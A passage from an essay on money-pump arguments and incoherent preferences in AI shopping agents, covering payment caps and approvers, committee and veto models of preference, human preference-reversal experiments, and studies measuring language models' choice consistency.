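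Developers can detect differences that users can't. If users' monthly spending results vary with a standard deviation of $50, nobody will notice a $4 loss in their own account. But a developer who tests two versions on 10,000 users each can estimate the average difference to within about $0.70, so a $4 difference would stand out. The developer can then replace the worse version for everyone without waiting for users to leave. So when losses are small, developers exert stronger selection than users, provided they measure the losses and have a reason to care about them.

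The equation also treats each model's losses as fixed, when they probably depend on how many incoherent agents there are. The same problem arises with firms. Blume and Easley found in 2002 that a firm's relative profitability can change as capital moves between firms, so the market may never settle and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

For shopping agents, the number of targets an exploiter can find matters most. Suppose a pump that can reach a million users costs $50,000 a month to run, and a cap limits the takings to $4 from each user with an incoherent agent. The pump covers its cost only if at least 12,500 users, or 1.25%, have such an agent. Below that share, the exploiter gives up, incoherent agents stop losing money, and nothing pushes their share down further. With a $30 cap, the exploiter would continue until the share fell below about 0.17%. A tighter cap therefore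 lets a larger group of incoherent agents persist, with no pump running that could expose them.

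## Treating the agent and its payment rules as one decision-maker

When a seller runs a money pump on an AI model, the model's payments must always pass a budget, an allowlist and perhaps a human approver. Users who switch products usually change the model and these controls together. So the argument that exploitable choosers lose out may apply to the composite decision-maker, meaning the agent and its payment rules treated as a single chooser.

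Grace comes close to this idea in her example of an agent that pays $15 for a red ball because it is Tuesday. The agent is coherent because it always values red balls more on Tuesdays, and its principal, who won't pay $13, is coherent too. Grace points out that the two together could still have done better, so a pair can waste money even when both members are consistent. Depending on the rules, a pair with an inconsistent agent might also be safe from being led through a series of trades that loses money. Most of the sources below are about committees, markets or abstract agents, so applying their results to payment rules is an inference.

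### A cap compared with an approver

The headphone shopper prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If a budget is the only rule, the shopper pays $2 fees to swap headphones until its spare $30 runs out, so the shopper and its budget, treated as one decision-maker, are still exploitable.

An approver who ranks C above B and B above A can limit the loss by reviewing every swap and vetoing any to a lower-ranked model. The agent pays $2 to go from A to B and $2 to go from B to C, and the approver allows both. When the seller offers A for C, the agent would accept but the approver refuses. The loss stops at $4, and the principal keeps C, the model the approver ranks highest.

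Whether the principal has lost anything depends on what C is worth to them. Suppose they value A at $120, B at $121 and C at $122. An approver who compares only the models lets them pay $4 in fees for a $2 improvement. An approver who also considers the fee would veto both swaps, because each costs $2 and adds only $1 of value.

An approver who considers fees also defeats the Upfront Money Pump, in which the seller charges $2 to leave the agent alone with A. The approver refuses because keeping A and losing $2 is worse than having A. If the seller then carries out his threat and offers C for A, the agent accepts because it expects to end up with B otherwise, and the principal gets C without paying any money.

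This protection doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. If every swap must move up a single ranking, the agent can never return to an item it has given up, so with n items it can make at most n − 1 swaps. That means at most two fees with three models, but up to 99 fees, or $198, with 100 models, so a principal whose approver ignores fees still needs a budget.

The approver's rule would also block a buyer who really prefers A to C. An approver can still impose the rule because it serves only one principal, but a card network can't because it also serves buyers with that preference.

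But the approver's own preferences matter. If the principal also prefers whichever model is better on two of the three features, they will approve every swap. They may also have no preference between some models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that making people choose between options they can't compare can make a fully rational person look less than rational. An approval screen with only "yes" and "no" buttons forces such a choice. If the principal can't rank the three models and a $2 fee doesn't change that, they will approve every swap if their rule is to reject only clearly worse options, and reject every swap if their rule is to approve only clearly better ones.

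Outside rules can make up for a lot of individual foolishness. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. When the rules prevented the programs from buying above their values or selling below their costs, the auctions achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. But these rules contain much more information than a spending cap, because someone has to specify what each good is worth to each buyer. They resemble the approver who considers fees. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, adds that only some market outcomes hold up regardless of how intelligent the traders are.

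### Committees whose members can all veto

The pair with the approver is still incoherent. It will swap A for B and B for C. But the agent refuses to swap A for C if it expects no further offers, and the approver refuses to swap C for A. The pair therefore prefers B to A and C to B but has no preference between A and C. That violates both transitivity and completeness, so no utility function describes the pair. It could even refuse a free swap from A to C and then pay $4 to reach C through B. Yet if it starts with A, swaps can never cost it more than two fees.

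*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) explains how a chooser can resist money pumps without a utility function. Its example is a committee that must agree unanimously to change its pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But it won't swap one topping for the other, so it keeps whichever it has. Although its preferences are incomplete, nobody can take its money by leading it through a cycle of trades, because every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off.

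Wentworth argues that any preferences without cycles can be represented by such a committee. Each member gives every option a score, and the committee accepts a swap only if no member's score falls. The smallest number of members that can reproduce a set of preferences is called its order dimension, which is two for the pizzas. The headphone pair doesn't quite fit this model because the agent's own preferences are circular. If two members with consistent scores both accepted B for A and C for B, they would also accept C for A.

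Wentworth's other example is a financial market, which can be very hard to exploit and still have no utility function. Its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which outsiders can't observe from prices alone. An agent's choices can depend on its remaining budget in the same way. The headphone shopper accepts a $2 swap with $30 left but can't with $1 left, so a seller who doesn't see the balance might think its preferences had changed.

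Wentworth leaves choices under uncertainty as an open problem, and vetoes are harder to interpret in such choices. Suppose an agent cares only about sound and an approver only about comfort. They have headphones that score 2 on both, and a seller offers to swap them for a mystery box. The box is equally likely to contain a pair that scores 6 on sound and 0 on comfort or a pair with those scores reversed. Each expects an average score of 3 on the quality they care about, so both agree. But whichever pair is in the box, either the agent or the approver would have vetoed a direct swap for it.

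*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this conflict is general. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, the independence axiom is incompatible with Negative Dominance, the principle that you shouldn't prefer one gamble to another unless you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. A composite with such preferences can't satisfy both when it has to buy under uncertainty.

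### Remembering what the agent turned down

An agent can also handle gaps in its preferences without an approver. Suppose it has no preference between a pair of headphones and a speaker, and a dollar or two either way doesn't change that. A seller charges it $1 to swap its headphones for the speaker, then another $1 to swap back. The agent ends up with the same headphones and $2 less. Its preferences allowed both swaps but didn't require either.

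Thornley proposes a policy under which the agent never chooses an option it strictly prefers less than one it has already turned down. When the seller offers the headphones back, the agent refuses because it has already turned down the chance to keep them and have $2 more. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, because the agent had no preference between the speaker and the headphones. This assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can reason backwards from the last one.

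Wentworth's committee avoids the same loss by refusing the first swap, but this caution can also make it miss a gain. Suppose the seller lets the committee trade its headphones for the speaker, and then the speaker for the same headphones with a free case. The committee refuses the first swap, so it never gets the case. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule for an agent that represents its incomplete preferences with several utility functions. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on all of these functions and better on at least one. If it knows about both offers, it accepts the first swap. It may then keep the speaker or trade it for the headphones with the case, since it has no preference between those two, but it never ends up with the headphones alone.

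Wentworth replies that real agents usually don't know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that they can assign probabilities to future offers and apply the rule to the resulting gambles. He adds that if an agent is entirely unaware that it could have had the case, missing it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences.

Gustafsson rejects Thornley's policy for a different reason. When the seller offers the headphones back, the agent can no longer choose to have them with $2 more, and he thinks this lost option gives it no reason to refuse. His view follows from a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options still ahead. *On Money-Pump Arguments* disputes the principle, arguing that agents do better in some decision problems if they also care about how they would have acted in situations that didn't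 arise. The dispute matters less for predicting what software will do, because a developer can program the policy whether or not it is rational.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) mathematically analyzes a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable given its preferences and was not strictly worse than another acceptable plan earlier on. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proof requires only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

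The headphone shopper fails this condition, so the rule can't protect it. But the shopper and its approver together satisfy the condition, even though their combined preferences aren't transitive. Petersen's simplest result applies to the pair and doesn't require foresight. If the pair knows what each trade will give it, its preferences can never force it into a sure loss.

Payment rules could help implement Thornley's policy, because the policy requires a record of what the agent gave up. AP2 already has the agent store its mandates and receipts, which show what it used to own. But if the record restarts with each mandate, the seller can take another $2 each time the principal signs a new one.

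### Whether the parts would make a deal

Wentworth later decided he had been wrong about committees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that members with vetoes can gain by making a contract, and that the contract completes the committee's preferences.

In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Their scores are as follows.

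| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Suppose John and David are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If each can veto a trade, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, for an average of 1.5 for John and 2 for David. Now suppose that, before they know which offer is coming, John promises to accept anchovy in place of mushroom and David promises to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. They then end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises both averages by 0.5. Together they act on a single ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

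If one offer is more likely than the other, this contract could leave one party worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If pepperoni is offered three times as often as anchovy, David's promise takes effect with probability one third. They then get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom.

A contract like this needs parties that have preferences, can waive their vetoes and can hold each other to the deal. A fixed cap or allowlist has no preferences, so it gains nothing from a waiver and can't make the contract that would complete the pair's preferences.

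The people who write the rules can make the combined preferences of the agent and approver more complete without changing the model. Suppose an approver vetoes all refurbished headphones and the agent declines every offer with slow delivery. The principal may be missing bargains in both cases. They could change the instructions to allow refurbished models that save at least $30 and slow delivery that saves at least $5. Each change fills a gap in the combined preferences.

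This drift may be slow, because a payment record shows what the agent bought but not the bargains it refused. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker who represents Wentworth argues that many real systems avoid money pumps, but far fewer take every certain gain. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other obstacles. For example, the members may disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no set of probabilities that suits them both.

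Their argument also works if a designer sets the preferences in advance and the agent never looks ahead. Thornley accepts that such a designer could improve results by completing the agent's preferences, but he denies that the agent would be under pressure to complete them itself. If he is right, the pressure to complete a shopping agent's preferences comes mainly from its provider, which can also change the rules.

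Petersen and Wentworth disagree about whether an agent can keep gaps in its preferences as it makes more choices. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that from then on the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete.

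Petersen proves a limit on this for agents that encounter options they hadn't foreseen. If options fall into groups that the agent can rank internally but not against each other, at least one option in each group stays unranked against those from the other groups. For example, an agent that can rank headphones against headphones and speakers against speakers, but not headphones against speakers, will always have at least one of each that it can't compare. The result assumes transitive preferences and no chance events. In either case the agent isn't losing money, so nobody needs to remove the remaining gaps in its preferences to prevent exploitation.

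### Combining several checkers

Many firms have more than one person or program check a purchase, and the way a firm combines their answers can make the result inconsistent even when each checker is consistent. Suppose a firm buys a product only if the price is fair and the product meets the firm's needs, and three reviewers vote on both questions.

| Reviewer | Is the price fair? | Does it meet the firm's needs? | Should the firm buy it? |
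|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for buying and still rejects the purchase. A vendor who can influence which questions the firm votes on can therefore influence whether it buys.

This problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent views from the judges, treats all judges alike and applies the same method to every question. Giving everyone a veto avoids the contradiction by leaving some questions unanswered. If the firm accepts a claim only when all three reviewers do, it accepts neither condition and doesn't buy.

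A similar result holds for preferences. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) considers methods of combining incomplete rankings of three or more options. It proves that the methods meeting conditions like those in Arrow's voting theorem are exactly the oligarchic ones. Under an oligarchic method, the group ranks one option at least as high as another only when every member of some fixed set does. One example is a committee in which every member has a veto.

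AP2 works roughly this way. The credential provider and the merchant can each stop a purchase, so there is no majority vote to produce a contradiction. But neither ranks products, so the cycle of swaps continues if every swap complies with the mandate.

### Rules adopted in advance

The philosopher McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent could avoid exploitation by being resolute. As Petersen explains, a resolute agent picks the plan it likes best at the start and carries it out, even if it later prefers something else. A resolute headphone shopper might decide to buy A and ignore all offers to exchange it. When the seller offers B, the shopper still prefers B to A but keeps to the plan.

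A mandate for a single purchase achieves the same result without requiring resolve, because the agent has already used the mandate by the time the seller offers B. This also avoids Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice, which is that an agent has no reason to stick to an old plan when it prefers an option that is still available. Here the agent can't buy B, so it doesn't have to choose against its current preferences.

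A budget is a much less specific commitment than a plan. It limits how much the agent can spend but doesn't stop it from wasting money within that limit. A detailed plan gives more protection but makes it harder to respond to new information. If A turns out to have a dangerous battery, a resolute agent that had planned for this possibility could exchange it, but an agent that has used up its mandate has to go back to the principal.

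### Where the pressure goes

These examples show that a provider can stop a money pump without making its model coherent. In the earlier example, the provider bears a tenth of the $20 that each of its million users loses, so a complete fix is worth $2 million to it. Retraining the model would cost $500,000. A check that gives each headphone model one score and blocks any swap that doesn't raise the score by more than the fee would cost $50,000. Either would pay for itself, but the provider will choose the check. Retraining would then save almost nothing more on headphones, so the provider would no longer have this incentive to retrain.

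The check works because its scores are a small utility function for headphones. The provider has made the rules coherent without changing the model. Competition may then favor products with good checks, even if their models have circular preferences. The check therefore weakens two of the three routes by which pressure could reach a model, the provider's incentive and market competition, provided it covers the trades that lose money.

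That condition becomes harder to meet as agents buy more kinds of things. Suppose it costs $100 to write and maintain the scores for one product category, and $500,000 to retrain the model so that it is consistent across all of them. Retraining is then cheaper once there are more than 5,000 categories. A provider that tried to write a rule for every purchase would in effect be building a second shopping agent. Comparisons across categories add to the cost of the scores, because an agent that chooses between a better laptop and a longer holiday needs scores that cover both.

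Experiments would have to show whether a model that trains behind such a check learns anything from the blocked swaps. If it doesn't, it will still have circular preferences when someone uses it without the check. Another company might license the model for its own shopping app, or a user might connect it to an account with no approver. The seller can then start again with A for B at $2, and the new users could not have learned of the problem from the product's years of clean payment records.

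## Experiments on whether small losses correct people's inconsistent choices

If checks block most of a model's bad trades during training, it may have only a few small losses to learn from. Economists have tested whether people learn from such losses by taking a few dollars from volunteers whose choices contradicted each other. The volunteers were students, shoppers and children, so applying the results to AI agents is an inference.

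### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Most of these experiments use a contradiction called preference reversal. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes a typical pair of bets. The safe bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The long shot gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose to play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

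The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971. When they let people play or sell the bets for real, 32% of responses showed it and 5% showed the opposite. They later found the original pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. They thought people naming a price start from the prize and don't subtract enough for the low chance of winning it.

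An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how to turn a reversal into a money pump. A student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein took him through three trades:

1. He pays 550 points for the long shot.
2. He swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers.
3. He sells the safe bet for 401 points, one more than his own price.

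The student ended up with neither bet and 149 points fewer. He noticed at once that he was losing, and laughed. But he was reluctant to lower his price for the long shot to 399, which he said would be "just to make myself look rational". The trades were hypothetical, so he lost nothing by hesitating.

### Taking a few dollars for each contradiction

Economists suspected that people answered carelessly because little depended on their answers. Grether and Plott tested this in 1979. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% contradicted themselves when they received a flat $7, and 70% did so when they played for real money. But Braga calculates that the usual kind of reversal fell slightly as a share of all responses, from 29% to 26%.

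Harrison objected in 1994 that even the real stakes were tiny. In one experiment, an inconsistent decision cost the subject an average of 0.64 cents, because only one decision in 18 counted. Braga replies that Harrison could measure only part of the cost, and that the true figure may be several times higher. He also suspects that people didn't notice the cost. When Harrison doubled the expected cost of misstating a price, people reversed their preferences about as often as before, though probably by smaller amounts.

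A money pump makes the loss from inconsistent choices hard to miss. In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) gave each subject $7 and six pairs of bets. Subjects chose between the bets in each pair and named a price for each of the twelve bets. They knew that the experimenter could make any trade consistent with their answers, but not that he planned to use those trades as a money pump.

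The experimenter then ran one round of trades for each pair on which a subject had reversed. Someone who chose the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5 lost $2. Everyone in this group then repeated all eighteen tasks. A comparison group did the tasks twice without the trades. Braga gives the results. The price gap is the difference between the two prices in a reversal.

| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
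|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Reversals fell by 34% in the pumped group and 11% in the other. Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after someone exploits them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pumped group started with more reversals and ended almost level with the other group. The price gap is somewhat better evidence, since it fell by 46% with the pump and 29% without it. The pumped subjects still reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs, so one round of losses didn't remove the inconsistency.

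In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) showed 83 people one pair of bets at a time. Nobody played the bets, but anyone whose prices contradicted their choice lost real money in a round of money-pump trades. They then faced the same pair again, until their prices matched their choice. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed 1.7 rounds on average to stop. Only five of them reversed on the second pair, and none on the third.

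These results suggest that people can still learn from a capped loss. A $30 fee budget would let the headphone seller complete five full circles, more than Chu and Chu's subjects usually needed. But a $4 cap would stop the shopper after two swaps, when it owned C, so it would never see itself paying to get back to A. A very tight cap could therefore prevent most of the loss but also keep the shopper from learning that its choices are inconsistent.

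All these subjects lost their own money within minutes of the answers that caused the loss, so their share s in the earlier formula for a provider's incentive was 1. A shopping agent loses its principal's money, and the model can change in response only if someone uses the loss to retrain or correct the agent. None of these experiments had one person choose while another paid, so they don't show whether losses would still correct the choices in that case.

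### What people learn from a pump

People who keep losing money on the same question will probably change their answer to it. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, are more interested in whether the lesson carries over to new questions. Chu and Chu's subjects applied it to new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that it also carried over to hypothetical bets whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Mostly, people lowered the prices they put on long shots.

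The loss may not have to be real. According to Loomes and colleagues, Cherry and Shogren got these effects in 2007 by teaching people about money pumps with hypothetical examples. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that playing out gambles without paying anyone also made answers more consistent, perhaps because people could keep score. If explanations and unpaid feedback work on AI models too, developers could correct an agent without anyone losing money, even under a spending cap. Losses would then matter less, but the correction would depend on developers choosing to do it.

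It is also unclear how well results from these pumps apply to circular preferences like the headphone shopper's. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman examined 620 reversals in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. In about two thirds, the person had overpriced the long shot. They priced it above a fixed sum, but then chose that sum over the bet. People who learn from a pump to lower that price are correcting a mistake the headphone shopper doesn't make, because the shopper chooses between models without pricing them.

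People sometimes choose in circles, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Braga reports four experiments by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 576 people chose between pairs of options drawn from sets of three. In 13.9% of cases the choices formed a circle in the direction the researchers' theory predicted, and in 2.9% they formed one in the opposite direction. The predicted circles became less common when the display made it harder to compare the options' outcomes side by side. Nobody exploited these circular choices to take money from the subjects, so the experiments don't show whether losing money would have made their choices consistent.

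Other researchers doubt that reversals reflect unstable preferences. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-evaluated earlier data in *Preference Reversals* and found that stable preferences with random errors explain the results very well when incentives reward honest answers. If so, a money pump may make people more careful without changing what they want.

Loomes and colleagues also point out that people rarely meet an obvious money pump except in a confidence trick. People probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, without making their preferences consistent. A provider could also have a shopping agent ignore unsolicited offers, which would stop the headphone seller but leave the agent's preferences circular.

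### Repeated markets without a pump

In an ordinary market, only some mistakes cost people money. Suppose someone bids £5 for a bet that is worth £3 to her. If the market price is £4, she buys it and overpays by £1, which gives her a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2, her excessive bid costs her nothing. The market discipline hypothesis, as Loomes and colleagues call it, is that people correct the mistakes that cost them money.

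In the experiment, 175 students bought and sold two bets in groups of five or seven. One bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the other an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end the students chose between the bets.

People usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. For the £18 bet, this gap fell from an average of £1.46 in the first round to £0.53 in the sixth. But preference reversals didn't decline. Over the same rounds, the number of students who reversed rose from 59 to 61 when measured by selling prices, and from 49 to 53 when measured by buying prices. The only sign of improvement was in the selling prices, where the usual kind of reversal fell from 49 to 42 while the opposite kind rose from 10 to 19.

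Loomes and colleagues suggest that people can learn from repeated auctions that haggling doesn't help, but can't learn from them that they overvalue long shots. Another possible reason is that the losses were hard to feel. The computer picked one round or the final choice at random, and subjects were paid only for that, after the experiment ended. Chu and Chu's subjects, by contrast, lost money each time they contradicted themselves.

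Some apparent learning in markets may only be imitation. In many experiments the second-highest bid sets the price when people buy, and the second-lowest asking price sets it when they sell. People who adjust toward the last price they saw will therefore tend to raise their bids and lower their asking prices, which narrows the gap between the two even if nobody has learned what the item is worth to them. Loomes and colleagues call this shaping, and to avoid the bias they set the price in their own auctions at the median bid or asking price.

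Cox and Grether had a more hopeful result in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), where bids generally matched choices after five repetitions of an auction. But Loomes and colleagues note that asking prices in that experiment followed earlier market prices, so shaping complicates the result. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer also studied whether bids drift toward past prices in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones* (2009), and their title suggests that experience doesn't simply make people more consistent. Shaping could even be harmful for a shopping agent. If the agent moves its valuation of headphones toward the prices it has seen, a seller can raise that valuation by posting high prices.

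### Children at a sportscard market

Field studies can follow people as they trade over months. List (2003) studied sportscard traders in *Does market experience eliminate market anomalies?* Loomes and colleagues report that the most experienced of these traders had the smallest gap between buying and selling prices. But this may be because people who are already consistent enjoy trading more or stay in the market longer.

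List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tried to separate these explanations by drawing new people into the trade. At a shopping mall, they gave children aged 6 to 18 eleven sheets, each listing different combinations of juice boxes and bags of chips. Each child picked one combination from every sheet and received the pick from one sheet, selected at random. A choice counted as a violation if it contradicted the child's other choices. For example, a child's other choices might show that she prefers combination Z to combination X, but she takes X when she could have had everything in Z and more.

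Among children who already traded sportscards, 66% made fully consistent choices, compared with 34% of the rest. List and Millimet then gave about $25 worth of cards to some of the children who didn't trade, choosing them by the hour they came to the mall. They tested the children again seven months later, using gum and candy bars.

Children who had received cards and traded them made, on average, 1.93 fewer violations than before, while those who had received none and stayed out of the market made 0.09 more. Children who became regular traders made 3.58 fewer, compared with 0.43 fewer for those who only traded or sold their gifts. This is some evidence that experience in one market can make people more consistent in another, without a money pump.

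The evidence isn't strong. Only 104 of the original 277 children came back, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gifts were random, but the decision to become a regular trader wasn't. To allow for this, List and Millimet compared everyone who had received a gift with everyone who hadn't, and the estimated effect on violations was smaller and not statistically significant.

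They also ran a market in which all the buyers were inexperienced children who had made inconsistent choices. After a few rounds, prices still settled near the level that standard economic theory predicts, but sellers took more of the gains than they did when buyers were experienced.

### How much an inconsistent shopper could lose

Counting violations doesn't distinguish a shopper who could lose a few cents from one who could lose half of what they spend. Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011 to measure this from purchase records. Suppose a shopper bought basket x₁ at prices p₁, x₂ at prices p₂ and so on up to xₙ, and each time could have bought the next basket in the series for no more money, with the first basket following the last. For this cycle, the index is

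Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ,

where pₖ · xₖ is the cost of basket k at the prices of the day. The top line adds up how much cheaper the next basket would have been each time, and the bottom line is total spending.

Suppose coffee costs $2.20 a pack and tea costs $1.70 in the first week, and a shopper buys three packs of coffee and two of tea for $10. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two packs of coffee and three of tea, again for $10. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost $9.50, which is $0.50 less than the shopper spent. The index is (0.50 + 0.50) / (10 + 10), or 5%.

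Someone who could trade at both weeks' prices could collect this money by buying each basket for $9.50 in the week when it was cheaper and selling it to the shopper for $10 at the other week's prices. He would make $1 on the shopper's $20 of spending, or 5%. This ratio of loss to gross spending also determined how much a pump could take from a capped agent. An agent that repeated this pattern under a $1,000 budget that counts gross purchases could lose about $50.

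The index measures what someone could take from the shopper, who may never meet anyone who tries. It can also count a change of taste as an inconsistency, for instance if the shopper had guests in the second week who preferred tea. To calculate the index for its own agent, a provider would need the prices of the goods the agent didn't buy as well as those it did, but receipts usually show only what it bought.

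## Experiments on AI agents' consistency, bargaining and budgets

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between any two options thousands of times and record every answer, whereas receipts rarely show what a shopper passed over. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models from around the time of GPT-4o. The models chose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers to estimate how often a model picks one outcome over another.

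They then drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated how often a model's choices formed a circle. A model that answered by coin flip would choose in a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single utility function could explain the answers. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the chance of choosing x over y is

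Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. These utilities predicted choices better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

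This is good evidence that larger models are more consistent, but not that they are hard to exploit. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so a 1% rate would still leave about 207,000 circles, and an exploiter can search for them instead of drawing at random. Pooling the two orders can also hide a weakness. A model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between all outcomes, but a seller who controls the order could get it to swap back and forth.

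A single ranking also fits newer models' choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. The small Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper's title also reports a "utility-behavior gap", so a model's stated ranking may be a poor guide to what it will work or pay for.

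### One noisy ranking or several

The fitted utilities treat a model's contradictions as random noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They tested seven openly available models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, from Qwen 2.5 to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit.

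If a model ranks its options consistently apart from some random noise, and it picks X over Y 80% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than noise could explain for nearly every model and task. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

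This is compatible with the low rate of circles in the largest models, because picking X over Z only 60% of the time would break the rule without forming a circle. Chawla and colleagues also tested smaller models on different questions.

They propose that a model answers as if it drew one of several consistent rankings each time. Suppose the headphone shopper judges each offer by sound, battery life or comfort, chosen at random each time. Every answer then follows a consistent ranking, but the agent still accepts each of the seller's swaps with probability two thirds, so its spare $30 lasts for about 22 offers instead of 15. If it chose one feature for the whole conversation, it would make at most two swaps.

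To estimate how many rankings a model uses, Chawla and colleagues calculate

exp(−Σ πₖ × log πₖ),

where πₖ is the share of answers that follow ranking k. Two equally common rankings give 2, while a 90/10 split gives about 1.4. Gemma 4 31B scored 1 on every task except jokes, where it scored 3.1. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 4.9 on the car dilemmas. But the violations were statistically significant even where one ranking fitted best, so multiple rankings can't be the whole explanation. A model might also compare options on different features depending on the pair, as the original headphone shopper does.

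Training a model to hold conversations may make its choices less consistent. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten models from Meta's Llama family on choices that involved chances of winning. Few tests found substantial evidence of intransitive choices, such as preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. All of those tests were on chat and instruction-following versions, not on the base models, which lack this extra training. Companies generally build agents on the versions that follow instructions.

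### Choices with prices and budgets

Other researchers use the approach behind the money pump index. They give a model budgets and prices, then check whether its purchases contradict each other. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 allocate budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. They measured its consistency with an index that equals 1 when no choices conflict. The shopper who alternated between coffee and tea would score 0.95, because the contradiction disappears if her budgets shrink by 5%. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

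Each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which gave fewer chances for contradictions than a real shop would. *Revealed Rationality* also cites a 2025 finding by Wen that assigning a model a role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made it substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. An agent may therefore pass a consistency test under one company's instructions but fail it under another's.

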